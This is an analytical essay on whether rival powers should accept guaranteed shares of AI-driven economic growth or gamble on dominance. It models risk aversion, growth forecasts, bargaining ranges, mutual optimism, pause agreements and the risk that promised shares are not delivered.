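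The research group Epoch AI gets faster growth from its GATE model, which combines AI development, automation and investment. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, and exceeds 30 percent once it has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent. But the model assumes a planner who invests whatever amount is best for society. Cunningham says this would have meant spending about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, not far below the annual output of the United States. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

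*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research that speeds up further research. It finds that growth becomes explosive if this feedback is stronger than the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of other work leads within six years to a singularity, where the equations give infinite output. Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic scenarios, in which faster innovation adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030. The contrast shows how much forecasts depend on which feedback a model includes.

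*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years and that rapid industrial expansion would probably follow. *The industrial explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe as rough research, considers how fast that expansion could be. AI would first direct human workers, raising physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year, and at that pace another seven years would be enough for a thousandfold expansion.

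Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* reaches a similar doubling time from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If labor were free, the economy could double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. This is evidence that raw materials and equipment wouldn't rule out such growth. It doesn't show how soon labor will be free, which is what skeptics dispute.

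The table converts these rates into multiples, assuming that growth jumps to each rate immediately and stays there. An actor with a 90 percent chance of winning prefers an even split at a multiple of 5.5 if γ is 2, and at a multiple of 512 if γ is 1.

| Annual growth | Example | Multiple after 15 years | Years to 5.5 | Years to 512 | Years to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median in Karger and colleagues | 1.4 | 69 | 253 | 280 |
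| 4.5% | Baseline in Moll and Imas | 1.9 | 39 | 142 | 157 |
| 15% | Extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues | 8.1 | 12 | 45 | 49 |
| 30% | GATE model | 51 | 6.5 | 24 | 26 |
| 100% | Free labor in Forethought | 33,000 | 2.5 | 9 | 10 |

A multiple of 1.5 to 2 is the best-supported assumption for the next 15 years. It fits past growth, and most economists who have considered very capable AI favor it. A thousandfold expansion within a few decades is possible, but it would require machines to take over nearly all physical work as well as cognitive work. No published model shows convincingly when that will happen.

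An actor can use expected utility to average over forecasts instead of choosing one. Suppose it sees an 80 percent chance that total resources will double and a 20 percent chance that they will grow a thousandfold. With logarithmic utility, the chance of thousandfold growth raises the break-even probability from 63 to 81 percent. With a γ of 2, it raises it only from 75 to 82 percent, because an actor whose returns diminish that fast gets half of all possible utility gains from the first doubling. With a γ of 0.5, the break-even probability is 69 percent, almost the same as if thousandfold growth were certain. A small chance of explosive growth therefore matters most to actors with a low γ, who are also the ones growth does least to discourage from gambling.

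### Gains beyond the horizon

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* relies on a huge expansion within the period that decision-makers plan for. Most people and institutions give less weight to the distant future, because leaders leave office, people die, and a forecast for 2100 may be wrong.

Impatience favors the contest only because of when the gains and losses arrive. If the settlement and the contest both paid out in 2076, discounting would shrink both utilities by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged. But a winner is twice as rich from the beginning as an actor who settles, while a loser who stays at 1 unit falls behind only gradually. An impatient actor gives more weight to the early years, when a loser is not yet far behind.

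Suppose the total grows at a steady, continuously compounded rate g, and the actor discounts future utility at a rate ρ. With logarithmic utility, the even split's advantage after t years is:

(1−p)·g·t − p·ln 2

The average value of t, weighted by the discount factor, is 1/ρ, so the actor should choose as if it faced a single decision with the multiple reached after 1/ρ years. That is 20 years at a discount rate of 5 percent and 100 years at 1 percent. For a γ of 2, the same calculation gives an effective multiple of 1 + g/ρ. This table converts the results into the annual growth an actor needs before it prefers an even split.

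| Chance of winning | γ | Growth needed at a 1% discount rate | Growth needed at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 2.1% | 11% |
| 75% | 2 | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 6.4% | 37% |
| 90% | 2 | 4.6% | 25% |

A patient actor with a γ of 2 and 90 percent odds of winning would settle for a guaranteed share if it expected growth near the top of Moll and Imas's range. With a 5 percent discount rate, it would need growth that only the explosive forecasts predict.

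Economists often assume the more patient rate. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025) uses a discount rate of about 1 percent and logarithmic utility in a model where productivity growth jumps to 30 percent once transformative AI arrives. Each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth at that moment, so households compete to save. In the baseline, this pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without that competition. Households compete this hard despite the rapid growth ahead because saving more reduces their consumption somewhat but carries no risk of a crushing defeat.

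Many real decision-makers have a much shorter horizon than Maresca's households. If a government with logarithmic utility counts only the next ten years and weights them equally, the relevant multiple is how much the total has grown after five years. At 30 percent growth a year, that is less than fourfold, compared with nearly fourteenfold over the full decade. The government would then gamble on dominance if it thought it had more than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

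## When would both rivals accept the same split?

The growth thresholds so far apply to one actor, but a government willing to accept half of everything still needs a rival willing to accept the other half. Each side should accept no less than its certainty equivalent, so a settlement is possible only if the two certainty equivalents add up to less than the total. The remainder is the joint gain, which the two sides can divide as they like.

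If both rivals are risk-neutral and fighting costs nothing, a split offers no joint gain, because each demands its average result from the gamble and the two averages add up to the total. If either side is risk-averse, it will accept less than its average result, which makes room for a deal. A split in proportion to the odds then gives each side about the same average result as the gamble, without the risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier Forethought paper, relies on this when it argues that a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of all of them.

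The costs of fighting can also make both rivals prefer a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states bargaining over $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so even risk-neutral states should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

### The range of acceptable splits

The contest has no such cost in Forethought's example of the United States and China, where the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both countries gain from a split there only because they are risk-averse. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each country values the contest the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 1 percent of the total.

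As the odds become more lopsided, the favored side's minimum demand rises much faster than the other side's falls. The joint gains in this table come from Forethought, and the minimum demands follow from its formula.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Joint gain | Joint gain as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
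| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

An even split suits both countries when the US chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range they can still settle, but only on unequal terms. If the US chance is 95 percent, the United States should refuse half, but a deal that gave it two thirds would leave both sides better off. Negotiators who accept only an even split as fair would then miss a joint gain of more than a third of the total.

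These results depend heavily on γ. The next table is an illustration that keeps Forethought's amounts and changes only the coefficient.

| γ | Each side's minimum at even odds | Joint gain at even odds | Favored side's minimum at 90% odds | Odds at which an even split suits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,550 | 49% | 8,118 | 30% to 70% |
| 1 | 100 | 98% | 3,981 | 8% to 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.96% | 10 | 0.01% to 99.99% |

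With a γ of 2, a country with a 90 percent chance of controlling everything would accept about 10 units out of 10,000, even though that is no more than it has today and leaves its rival the other 9,990. At this γ and these odds, the gamble is never worth more than ten times what the loser keeps, however large the prize.

It's hard to believe any government would sign such a deal. The formula depends only on a country's own holdings, so 10 units are worth the same whether the rival has 10 or 9,990. In practice, a rival with nearly a thousand times as much could probably take those 10 units or dictate how their owner used them, so the settlement would give the rival dominance without a fight.

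The model is therefore a poor guide to very unequal splits, but the case for an even split doesn't depend on them. Suppose neither country would feel safe with less than a third of the total. At even odds, the acceptable splits would then give each country between one third and two thirds, which still includes an even split.

### Which split would bargaining reach?

Within the range of acceptable splits, the one the rivals choose can depend on who makes the offer. Suppose the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning and both sides have logarithmic utility. If China can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it should offer the United States just over 3,981 units and keep the rest. If the United States makes the offer instead, it can keep about 9,997 units. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes how a state that knows its opponent's certainty equivalent for fighting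 can offer exactly that amount and keep everything the two save by not fighting.

Less one-sided bargaining gives results in between. If the two sides divide the joint gain equally, the United States gets 6,989 units. Under the mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule, they choose the split that maximizes the product of their utility gains over having no deal. In this illustration, that gives the United States about 8,850 units, more than twice its minimum.

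Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that the theories of Nash and Ariel Rubinstein both predict that two players will divide the surplus evenly. In Rasmusen's model, each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that talks break down. Players in equal positions again split the surplus evenly, but a more risk-averse player gets less.

Risk aversion makes a party more willing to settle but can worsen the terms it gets. Suppose the odds are even and China is more risk-averse, with a γ of 1 compared with 0.5 for the United States. Nash's rule then gives the United States about 7,820 units and China about 2,180. This disadvantage can disappear if the agreement might leave a party worse off than no deal would, because a cautious party then needs better terms before it will sign.

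### The case for agreeing early

Forethought argues that rivals should settle as soon as they can, because the joint gain tends to shrink as it becomes clearer who would win. The argument depends on both sides having the same estimate of p and being unable to predict which way it will move. If everyone expected the US chance to rise from 80 to 85 percent by next year, they should already put it at 85. Today's estimate must therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, which makes it a martingale.

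In the example, the joint gain is:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

Plotted against p, the joint gain peaks at even odds and curves downward everywhere. News that moves the odds away from even therefore lowers the joint gain by more than an equal move toward even raises it. Suppose the US chance is 80 percent now, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90 percent. The joint gain is 8,409 units today. After the news it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685.

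That fall of 724 units overstates what the two sides lose by waiting if they would still settle afterward. They would have the same 10,000 units to divide, and the joint gain would be smaller only because their minimum demands had risen on average. They would lose only certainty about their shares.

If the two sides always divide the joint gain equally, the United States gets 5,789 units from a deal today and either 5,308 or 6,989 from a deal after the news. With logarithmic utility, that uncertain later deal is worth as much to the United States as a guaranteed 6,091 units. For China, a deal today provides 4,211 units and waiting is worth 3,759. Waiting therefore lowers the two sides' combined value by about 150 units, or 1.5 percent of the total.

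The stronger side gains from delay here and the weaker side loses. Forethought reaches the same conclusion, which contradicts the intuition that the weaker side should delay. It adds that the weaker side can offer more generous terms in exchange for an early deal. In this illustration, both sides should prefer an immediate deal to waiting if the deal gives the United States between 6,091 and 6,241 units.

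This range is narrow, so a modest benefit from waiting could outweigh the argument for settling early. Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people may sign away resources before they understand their value. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A treaty with an expiry date would limit such mistakes, but the new terms would favor whoever was stronger by then, so the rivals would lose much of the benefit of settling early.

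The case for haste is much stronger if waiting rules out a deal altogether. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. The paper applies the same argument within a country. Nearly everyone might agree now that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who expect to gain power from AI will have less reason to agree later.

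The martingale assumption also applies only to forecasts of a single contest. Rivals may know that the odds would differ if they fought at another time. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning this year and a 40 percent chance next year has a reason to fight now, even if both sides agree on those figures. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war because the rising side can't commit to honoring today's terms once it is stronger.

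Actual diplomacy is far from dividing future resources. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China and the United States agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

### Rivals who disagree about the odds

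Two rivals can both be optimistic about winning and still accept the same split. In Forethought's example, if each country puts its own chance of winning at 90 percent, each demands 3,981 units, and the total of about 7,960 fits within the 10,000 available. If each puts its chance at 95 percent, the demands total about 12,600 and no settlement can satisfy both. The limit is about 92.5 percent, where each side demands half.

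With logarithmic utility, the rivals can therefore be very overconfident and still reach a deal, since their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to 185 percent. With a γ of 0.5, a deal fails once each side puts its own chance above about 70 percent. The limit is also about 70 percent in Fearon's $100 example, where the states are risk-neutral but fighting is costly. If both states in that example feel certain of victory, each demands $80, which is more in total than the $100 available.

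Both rivals can accept the same split even if one is more confident than the other. If the United States puts its chance of dominance at 95 percent and China puts its own at 80 percent, they demand about 6,310 and 1,585 units, which leaves more than 2,000 to share. The United States would refuse an even split because half is less than it demands.

Fearon considers three explanations for why two well-informed governments could disagree so much. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric, analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not. Fearon counts only the third, private information, as fully rational. He follows the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Governments could share what they know, but they have an incentive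 to misrepresent their strength to get better terms.

Some theorists doubt that mutual optimism could lead rational rivals to war. If each side knows that the other is also confident, both should become less sure of winning. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay called the explanation theoretically incoherent. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that this criticism overlooks how bargaining works. A side that doesn't know its rival's strength has to weigh the benefit of demanding better terms against the higher risk of refusal.

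Forethought's numbers can illustrate this trade-off. Suppose China knows whether it is weak, with a 50 percent chance of winning, or strong, with a 90 percent chance, but the United States doesn't. The United States makes one offer, and if China refuses, a contest follows. A weak China would accept just over 100 units, but a strong China would need just over 3,981. If both countries have logarithmic utility, the United States should risk the low offer only if it thinks the chance that China is strong is below about 6 percent. If the US γ is 0.5, that limit rises to about 25 percent. A contest can therefore begin even though both countries would have preferred some other split to fighting.

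### Agreeing to pause

Rivals might also agree to slow down without deciding who gets what. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Pausing only delays the contest, which one state still wins.

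A safe win is worth 1 in this model. Losing safely is worth 1 − a, where a is the winner's advantage. If a is 1 the loser gets nothing, and if a is 0 losing is as good as winning. A catastrophe costs both states C. When both states pause, neither has a reason to break the pause if, for each of them:

C ≥ (a / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−B)) · (1 − P) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures the extra speed from racing. In one of the paper's main scenarios, where B is 1.5, the formula requires C to be at least 1.6 if the rivals are equally strong and the winner takes everything. A catastrophe must then be more than one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the required C is only 0.8. If the advantage is below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing everything.

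The two states may still race even when mutual pausing is stable. If the rivals are equal and the winner takes everything, mutual racing is also stable until C reaches about 8.9. Below that, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. An advantage of 0.7 lowers this threshold as well, to about 5.9.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race in which the leader's payoff falls as the follower's market share rises. Neither model includes negotiations over a split, but a settlement that guaranteed the loser a share would reduce the winner's advantage and so make a pause easier to sustain.

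A guaranteed share would matter most to the weaker side because it gives that side something to lose, whereas a pause without a settlement leaves it with poor odds. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if one state has a 90 percent chance of winning and the winner takes everything, the stronger state has no reason to break a mutual pause at any C above zero. The weaker state keeps to the pause only if C is at least 3.7. In Forethought's example, by contrast, the stronger side is harder to satisfy.

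In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in guarantees about their use, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when a state would break a treaty that preserves the balance of power. They value the treaty at 1, victory at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at zero. If breaking the treaty starts a race with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should keep to the treaty unless its chance of winning, if no catastrophe occurs, is more than 74 percent. They add that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader that would otherwise refuse to join.

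Their value for victory, 1.5 times that of the treaty, implies fairly slow diminishing returns, with a γ of about 0.4 under Forethought's amounts and an even split. With logarithmic utility, victory would be worth only 1.08 times as much as the treaty, and the 10 percent risk of catastrophe would deter a state from breaking the treaty even if it were otherwise certain to win.

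## Do ordinary measures of risk aversion apply to a thousandfold gain?

All the thresholds so far apply a γ estimated from ordinary life to amounts far larger than any in the data. A thousandfold gain would raise the average American's consumption from about $40,000 a year to $40 million. In the thousandfold contest between equal rivals, the winner ends up with 2,000 times what the loser keeps, a range of about eleven doublings. The widest gamble in Barsky's survey, an even chance of doubling or halving income, covers only two doublings. The range is narrower still when researchers pay real money. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu 2015) calls its experiment high-stakes because subjects could win up to a week's salary, or about 2 percent of a year's income.

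### Small bets and absurd refusals

Matthew Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) shows how badly conclusions from small gambles can fail for large ones. Rabin considers someone who maximizes the expected utility of total wealth and turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Many people would refuse this bet, and Rabin assumes that this person would refuse it at any level of wealth.

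The refusal means that the next $11 is worth no more to the person than the last $10. On average, each dollar just above their current wealth is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as each dollar just below it. With diminishing marginal utility, the top dollar of this $21 range must also be worth at most 10/11 as much as the bottom one. If the person would refuse the same bet when slightly richer, the value of a dollar falls by another eleventh over the next $21, and so on. By the time they are $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth only about 1 percent as much as before.

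This puts an absurdly low limit on the value of any prize. Measured by what a dollar is worth to the person now, the first $21 of a prize is worth at most $21, the next $21 is worth at most 10/11 of that, and so on, so even an infinite prize is worth at most $231. Each dollar lost matters at least as much as the one before, so by this rough calculation, losing about $165 outweighs any possible gain. Rabin's full theorem lowers that figure to $100, which means the person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount of money.

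The theorem assumes only that more wealth is better and that marginal utility never rises, so it covers CRRA. Under CRRA, the γ implied by refusing a bet depends on what the person counts as their wealth. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must have a γ of at least 1 if they count their wealth as $1,100, and at least 91 if they count it as $100,000.

Rabin concludes that diminishing marginal utility doesn't explain people's caution about small bets, and suggests loss aversion and a habit of judging each risk separately as explanations instead. But Rabin thinks it probably explains much of their caution about large financial risks. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on γ for a contest over dominance, though γ shouldn't be measured with small bets.

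Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) reject Rabin's premise in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*. Refusing a small gamble over a range of wealth implies a minimum level of risk aversion, and they find that the absurd refusals follow only when this minimum is higher than the values seen in practice. On their view, people refuse small bets, but not over a wide enough range of wealth for Rabin's argument to work.

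Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, tested Rabin's premise that people keep refusing small gambles when they have more money. Each of 590 students at Georgia State University made 28 choices between a certain sum and a gamble that paid slightly more on average. When the certain sum was $15, students had about a 68 percent chance of choosing it. When it was $135, with gains and losses of similar size, the chance was 33 percent. Contrary to the premise, the students became more willing to gamble as the experimenters gave them more money.

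But this result also suggests that the students weren't thinking about their total wealth. An extra $120 is a tiny part of what a student will earn in a lifetime, so it should hardly affect choices based on lifetime wealth. Logarithmic utility over the laboratory money alone predicts the switch. A student with that utility would reject an even chance of losing $8 or gaining $10 when holding $15, but accept it when holding $135.

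Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarizes a related reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argue that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. If people evaluate the money from each gamble separately, their refusals no longer imply anything absurd about large sums. But then their refusals also imply nothing about the value of total resources, and the choice between a share and a gamble on dominance depends on that value.

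*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that people judge small gambles in isolation from the other risks they face. It considers someone whose wealth already varies for unrelated reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation above $200 and large losses are not too rare, accepting Rabin's $10 and $11 bet raises the chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept it, whether or not they follow expected utility.

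Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, in which 71 percent turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. Yet most investors face much more risk than that. The daily change in the value of $100,000 held in a stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000.

The average laboratory curvature of 0.33 is therefore best read as a measure of how people value experimental winnings, and it is poor evidence of how much an actor with 1,000 units would value another 1,000. Choices about working hours and lifetime income are more relevant because they involve a much larger part of people's resources, but they too cover only a few doublings.

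### Doubling $100,000 and doubling $100 million

Drexler's caveat about scale concerns very high incomes. Most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 a year than one of $100 million, although logarithmic utility treats the two gains as equal.

People may judge outcomes relative to what they have now, as Drexler suggests. If so, someone who already had $100 million a year would be as eager to double it as other people are to double $100,000. But a constant γ above 1 would produce the same pattern, as would a γ that is about 1 at ordinary incomes and rises with wealth.

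Asking people with ordinary incomes can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict that they will care little about the larger doubling. Rich people provide a better test, because if γ is well above 1 at high incomes, each further doubling should add less to their well-being than the one before.

Well-being doesn't seem to stop rising with income, even at high incomes. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) analyzes 1.7 million reports from about 33,000 employed American adults. Both their feelings during the day and their satisfaction with life rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) reports a similar relationship in several other datasets, with no sign of an income beyond which well-being stops rising.

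These surveys include few very rich people. A later study by Matthew Killingsworth, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, compares ordinary American workers with millionaires and people from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Life satisfaction averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes.

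This is evidence against a γ that rises steeply with wealth, but it isn't conclusive. The studies compare different people, and people who are satisfied with life may find it easier to get rich. Status may also explain part of the pattern, as in the surveys used by Layard and colleagues. In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues found a weaker pattern in two samples of more than 4,000 millionaires. Wealthier millionaires were happier only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and the differences were modest.

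If people do judge outcomes from where they stand, that can remove the effect of growth, even though it may seem to help Drexler's argument. Baillon and colleagues found that most of their subjects compared outcomes either with what they already had or with a security level, the largest amount they could guarantee themselves.

In the contest between equal rivals, an actor that measures gains from its present holdings gains nothing if it loses, G − 1 units if the rivals split evenly, and 2G − 2 units if it wins. Because the split always yields half the winner's gain, applying the laboratory curvature of 0.33 to these gains gives a break-even probability of 63 percent whether resources grow tenfold or a millionfold.

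An actor that starts from its security level already thinks of the guaranteed half as its own, so by gambling it could gain or lose G − 1 units. It might weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, the average in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, and otherwise value every unit equally. The break-even probability would then be 66 percent, again at every growth multiple.

Drexler's conclusion can still hold for an actor that judges outcomes by gains if the curvature of its utility function increases with the size of the gain. The case for sharing then depends on that increase, because the starting point alone does not favor sharing.

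### Curvature at the top

Nobody knows how risk aversion (γ) behaves at a thousand times today's holdings, and the choice between a guaranteed share and the gamble can depend entirely on it. The table shows the probability of winning at which the gamble is as good as an even split, if γ changes at ten times today's holdings. In the gamble, the loser keeps 1 unit and the winner gets the rest. All the figures are illustrative.

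| γ up to tenfold | γ beyond tenfold | G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1,000 | G = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 78% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.9998% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 72% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 92% | 84% | 77% | 71% |

We join two curves by choosing constants that keep both utility and marginal utility continuous at 10 units. For example, if γ rises from 1 to 2 there, utility is ln c up to 10 units and ln 10 + 1 − 10/c beyond. The first tenfold gain is then worth 2.3, and all further gains together are worth less than 1. An even split of a thousandfold expansion is worth 3.293 and winning is worth 3.298, so the actor would accept at most a 1 in 660 risk of losing.

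The three actors whose γ is 1 up to tenfold would make identical choices in any gamble whose outcomes all lie in that range. An economist who saw only those choices could not tell that one actor needs a 71 percent chance of winning before it will gamble on the thousandfold contest and another needs 99.8 percent.

The actor in the last row is cautious about ordinary risks, with a γ of 2 for expansions up to tenfold. If that value applied everywhere, the actor would gamble on the thousandfold contest only if its chance of winning were above 99.95 percent, but 77 percent is enough. Growth beyond tenfold makes it less willing to settle for a guaranteed share.

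For very large expansions, the break-even probability depends only on the shape of the utility curve at the highest levels of resources, provided that the loser keeps a fixed amount. If γ is 0.5 at those levels, the probability approaches 71 percent, the same limit as for an actor whose γ is 0.5 throughout. If utility has an upper limit, the probability approaches 100 percent, because half of a vast total is worth almost as much as all of it. Growth gives an actor who values resources linearly no added reason to settle, since its break-even probability is 50 percent at every multiple.

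Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, study utility functions with a γ above 1 near ruin and below 1 at great wealth. In their main example, an investor chooses how to divide money between a stock and cash, then keeps that division for many periods. Each period, the stock has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 percent and otherwise loses 80 percent, while cash always loses 3 percent. The investor's utility from wealth w is w − 1/w, which is almost a straight line when w is large but falls without limit as w approaches zero.

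This investor puts about 87 percent in the stock, while a risk-neutral investor would put in everything. Over a long period, the first investor almost certainly becomes very rich, so an economist would see choices only on the straight part of the curve and estimate γ at zero. The economist would find the investor's caution puzzling, because it comes from a fear of ruin, and ruin is too rare for that part of the curve to appear in the data.

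Data on ordinary people have the opposite gap, because they cover modest holdings but not enormous ones. The same utility function can still illustrate when the utility of very small holdings matters in a contest over dominance. With thousandfold growth, the break-even probability is 50 percent if the loser keeps 1 unit, 67 percent if it keeps a thousandth of a unit and 92 percent if it keeps a ten-thousandth. More growth weakens even this reason for caution, since millionfold growth brings the break-even probability back to about 50 percent when the loser keeps a thousandth of a unit.

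Eden and colleagues say they are open to the view that expected utility is implausible over very long horizons, because it lets extremely unlikely events determine the choice. A contest over dominance need not involve tiny probabilities, but it raises a similar problem because parts of the utility function that nobody has observed can determine the answer.

Some people seem to want only a limited amount of money. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Someone who meant this literally would refuse any risk once a guaranteed share provided that amount, because winning more would add nothing.

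But between 8 and 39 percent of people in each country wanted as much money as they could get. These people tended to value power and success, as many leaders of governments and large companies presumably do. The question was also about a person's own life. A leader who has everything they want for themselves may still want resources for an army, a religion or a political cause, and those uses may have no comparable limit.

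### Caring about rank

The gambles in this evidence leave everyone else's wealth unchanged. If someone in Barsky's survey takes the risky job, their neighbors are no richer or poorer. A gamble on dominance changes everyone's position, because it leaves the winner far above the loser.

A simple utility function can include both concerns. Let c be an actor's own holdings and r its rival's, and let θ (theta) be the weight on relative position, between 0 and 1:

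u = (1−θ)·ln c + θ·ln(c/r)

This simplifies to ln c − θ·ln r, so the actor likes its own wealth and dislikes its rival's. To get a sense of θ, suppose your income doubles. If everyone else's income would have to quadruple to cancel out your gain, your θ is 0.5. If it would have to rise eightfold, your θ is one third.

In the standard contest, where the winner has about 2G units and the loser 1, the three utilities are:

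Even split: (1−θ)·ln G

Winning: ln 2G

Losing: −θ·ln 2G

Putting these into the formula for the break-even probability gives:

p* = (ln G + θ·ln 2) / ((1+θ)·ln 2G)

As G grows, ln 2 becomes negligible relative to ln G, so the ratio of ln G to ln 2G approaches 1 and the break-even probability p* approaches 1/(1+θ). For an actor with a θ of 0.5, growth can never raise p* above two-thirds. If resources grow a thousandfold, p* is 64 percent for this actor, compared with 91 percent for one that cares only about its own holdings (θ = 0). If θ is 1, only relative position matters, and p* is 50 percent however much resources grow.

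Growth has this limited effect because it also makes the contest more unequal. It makes both sides richer under an even split, but it increases the winner's lead by the same factor. A 2,000-fold lead in wealth makes victory better and defeat worse.

When rivals care about rank, it also takes much less overconfidence to stop them from agreeing to share. Suppose each rival puts its own chance of winning the thousandfold contest at 70 percent. With logarithmic utility and no concern for rank, both would gladly accept an even split. If both have a θ of 0.5, neither would accept it, and any other split would make one of them even less willing.

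Comparisons between countries provide some evidence that θ is below 1. According to *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, well-being rises with income both across countries and within them. If people cared only about their rank among their compatriots, living in a richer country wouldn't make them happier on average. The same comparison could in principle measure θ. In the formula, doubling one person's income adds ln 2 to their utility, while doubling everyone's adds only (1−θ)·ln 2. So the more people care about rank, the less well-being should rise with income across countries than within them. But people may also compare themselves with foreigners, which would make θ hard to measure this way.

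Bain and Bongiorno found that people with unlimited wants tend to value power. This suggests that θ varies a great deal and may be highest among those most tempted by dominance, but it doesn't give a value for θ. Even a precise figure for individuals might not apply to governments, because a state with a much stronger rival may fear for its survival, whereas a household can live comfortably next to a much richer one.

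In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies that great abundance reduces concern about relative position "to some degree". Everyone could have a high standard of living even if wealth remained very unequal. Some goods, such as information, are also non-rivalrous, so one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

In the formula, abundance alone can't raise the limit of 1/(1+θ), so Drexler's reply works only if θ falls as people get richer. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the limit from 67 to 83 percent. Drexler also asserts, without developing the argument there, that rivals can build stable defenses even if one has far more resources than the other. This would help with states that care about rank mainly because they fear attack, but not with an actor that wants power over its rival for its own sake, because an even split denies it that power however large the total becomes.

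## What if the promised share may not be delivered?

A government that accepts half of a future total depends on its rival to honor the deal after that total has grown a thousandfold. The delivery probability, q, is the chance that an actor receives its promised share.

Suppose a broken promise leaves the actor with L, exactly what it would have kept after losing a contest. Settling is then a gamble too, with an expected utility of q·u(S) + (1−q)·u(L). The contest is worth p·u(W) + (1−p)·u(L). Subtracting u(L) from both shows that the actor should settle if:

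q·[u(S) − u(L)] > p·[u(W) − u(L)]

The first bracket divided by the second is the break-even probability p*, so the condition is q > p/p*. The table shows this condition for an even split of a thousandfold expansion in which a loser keeps 1 unit. This and the other calculations for rival states below are illustrations.

| Chance of winning | Delivery probability needed, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
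| 50% | 71% | 55% | 50.03% |
| 80% | no promise is enough | 88% | 80.04% |
| 90% | no promise is enough | 99% | 90.05% |
| 95% | no promise is enough | no promise is enough | 95.05% |

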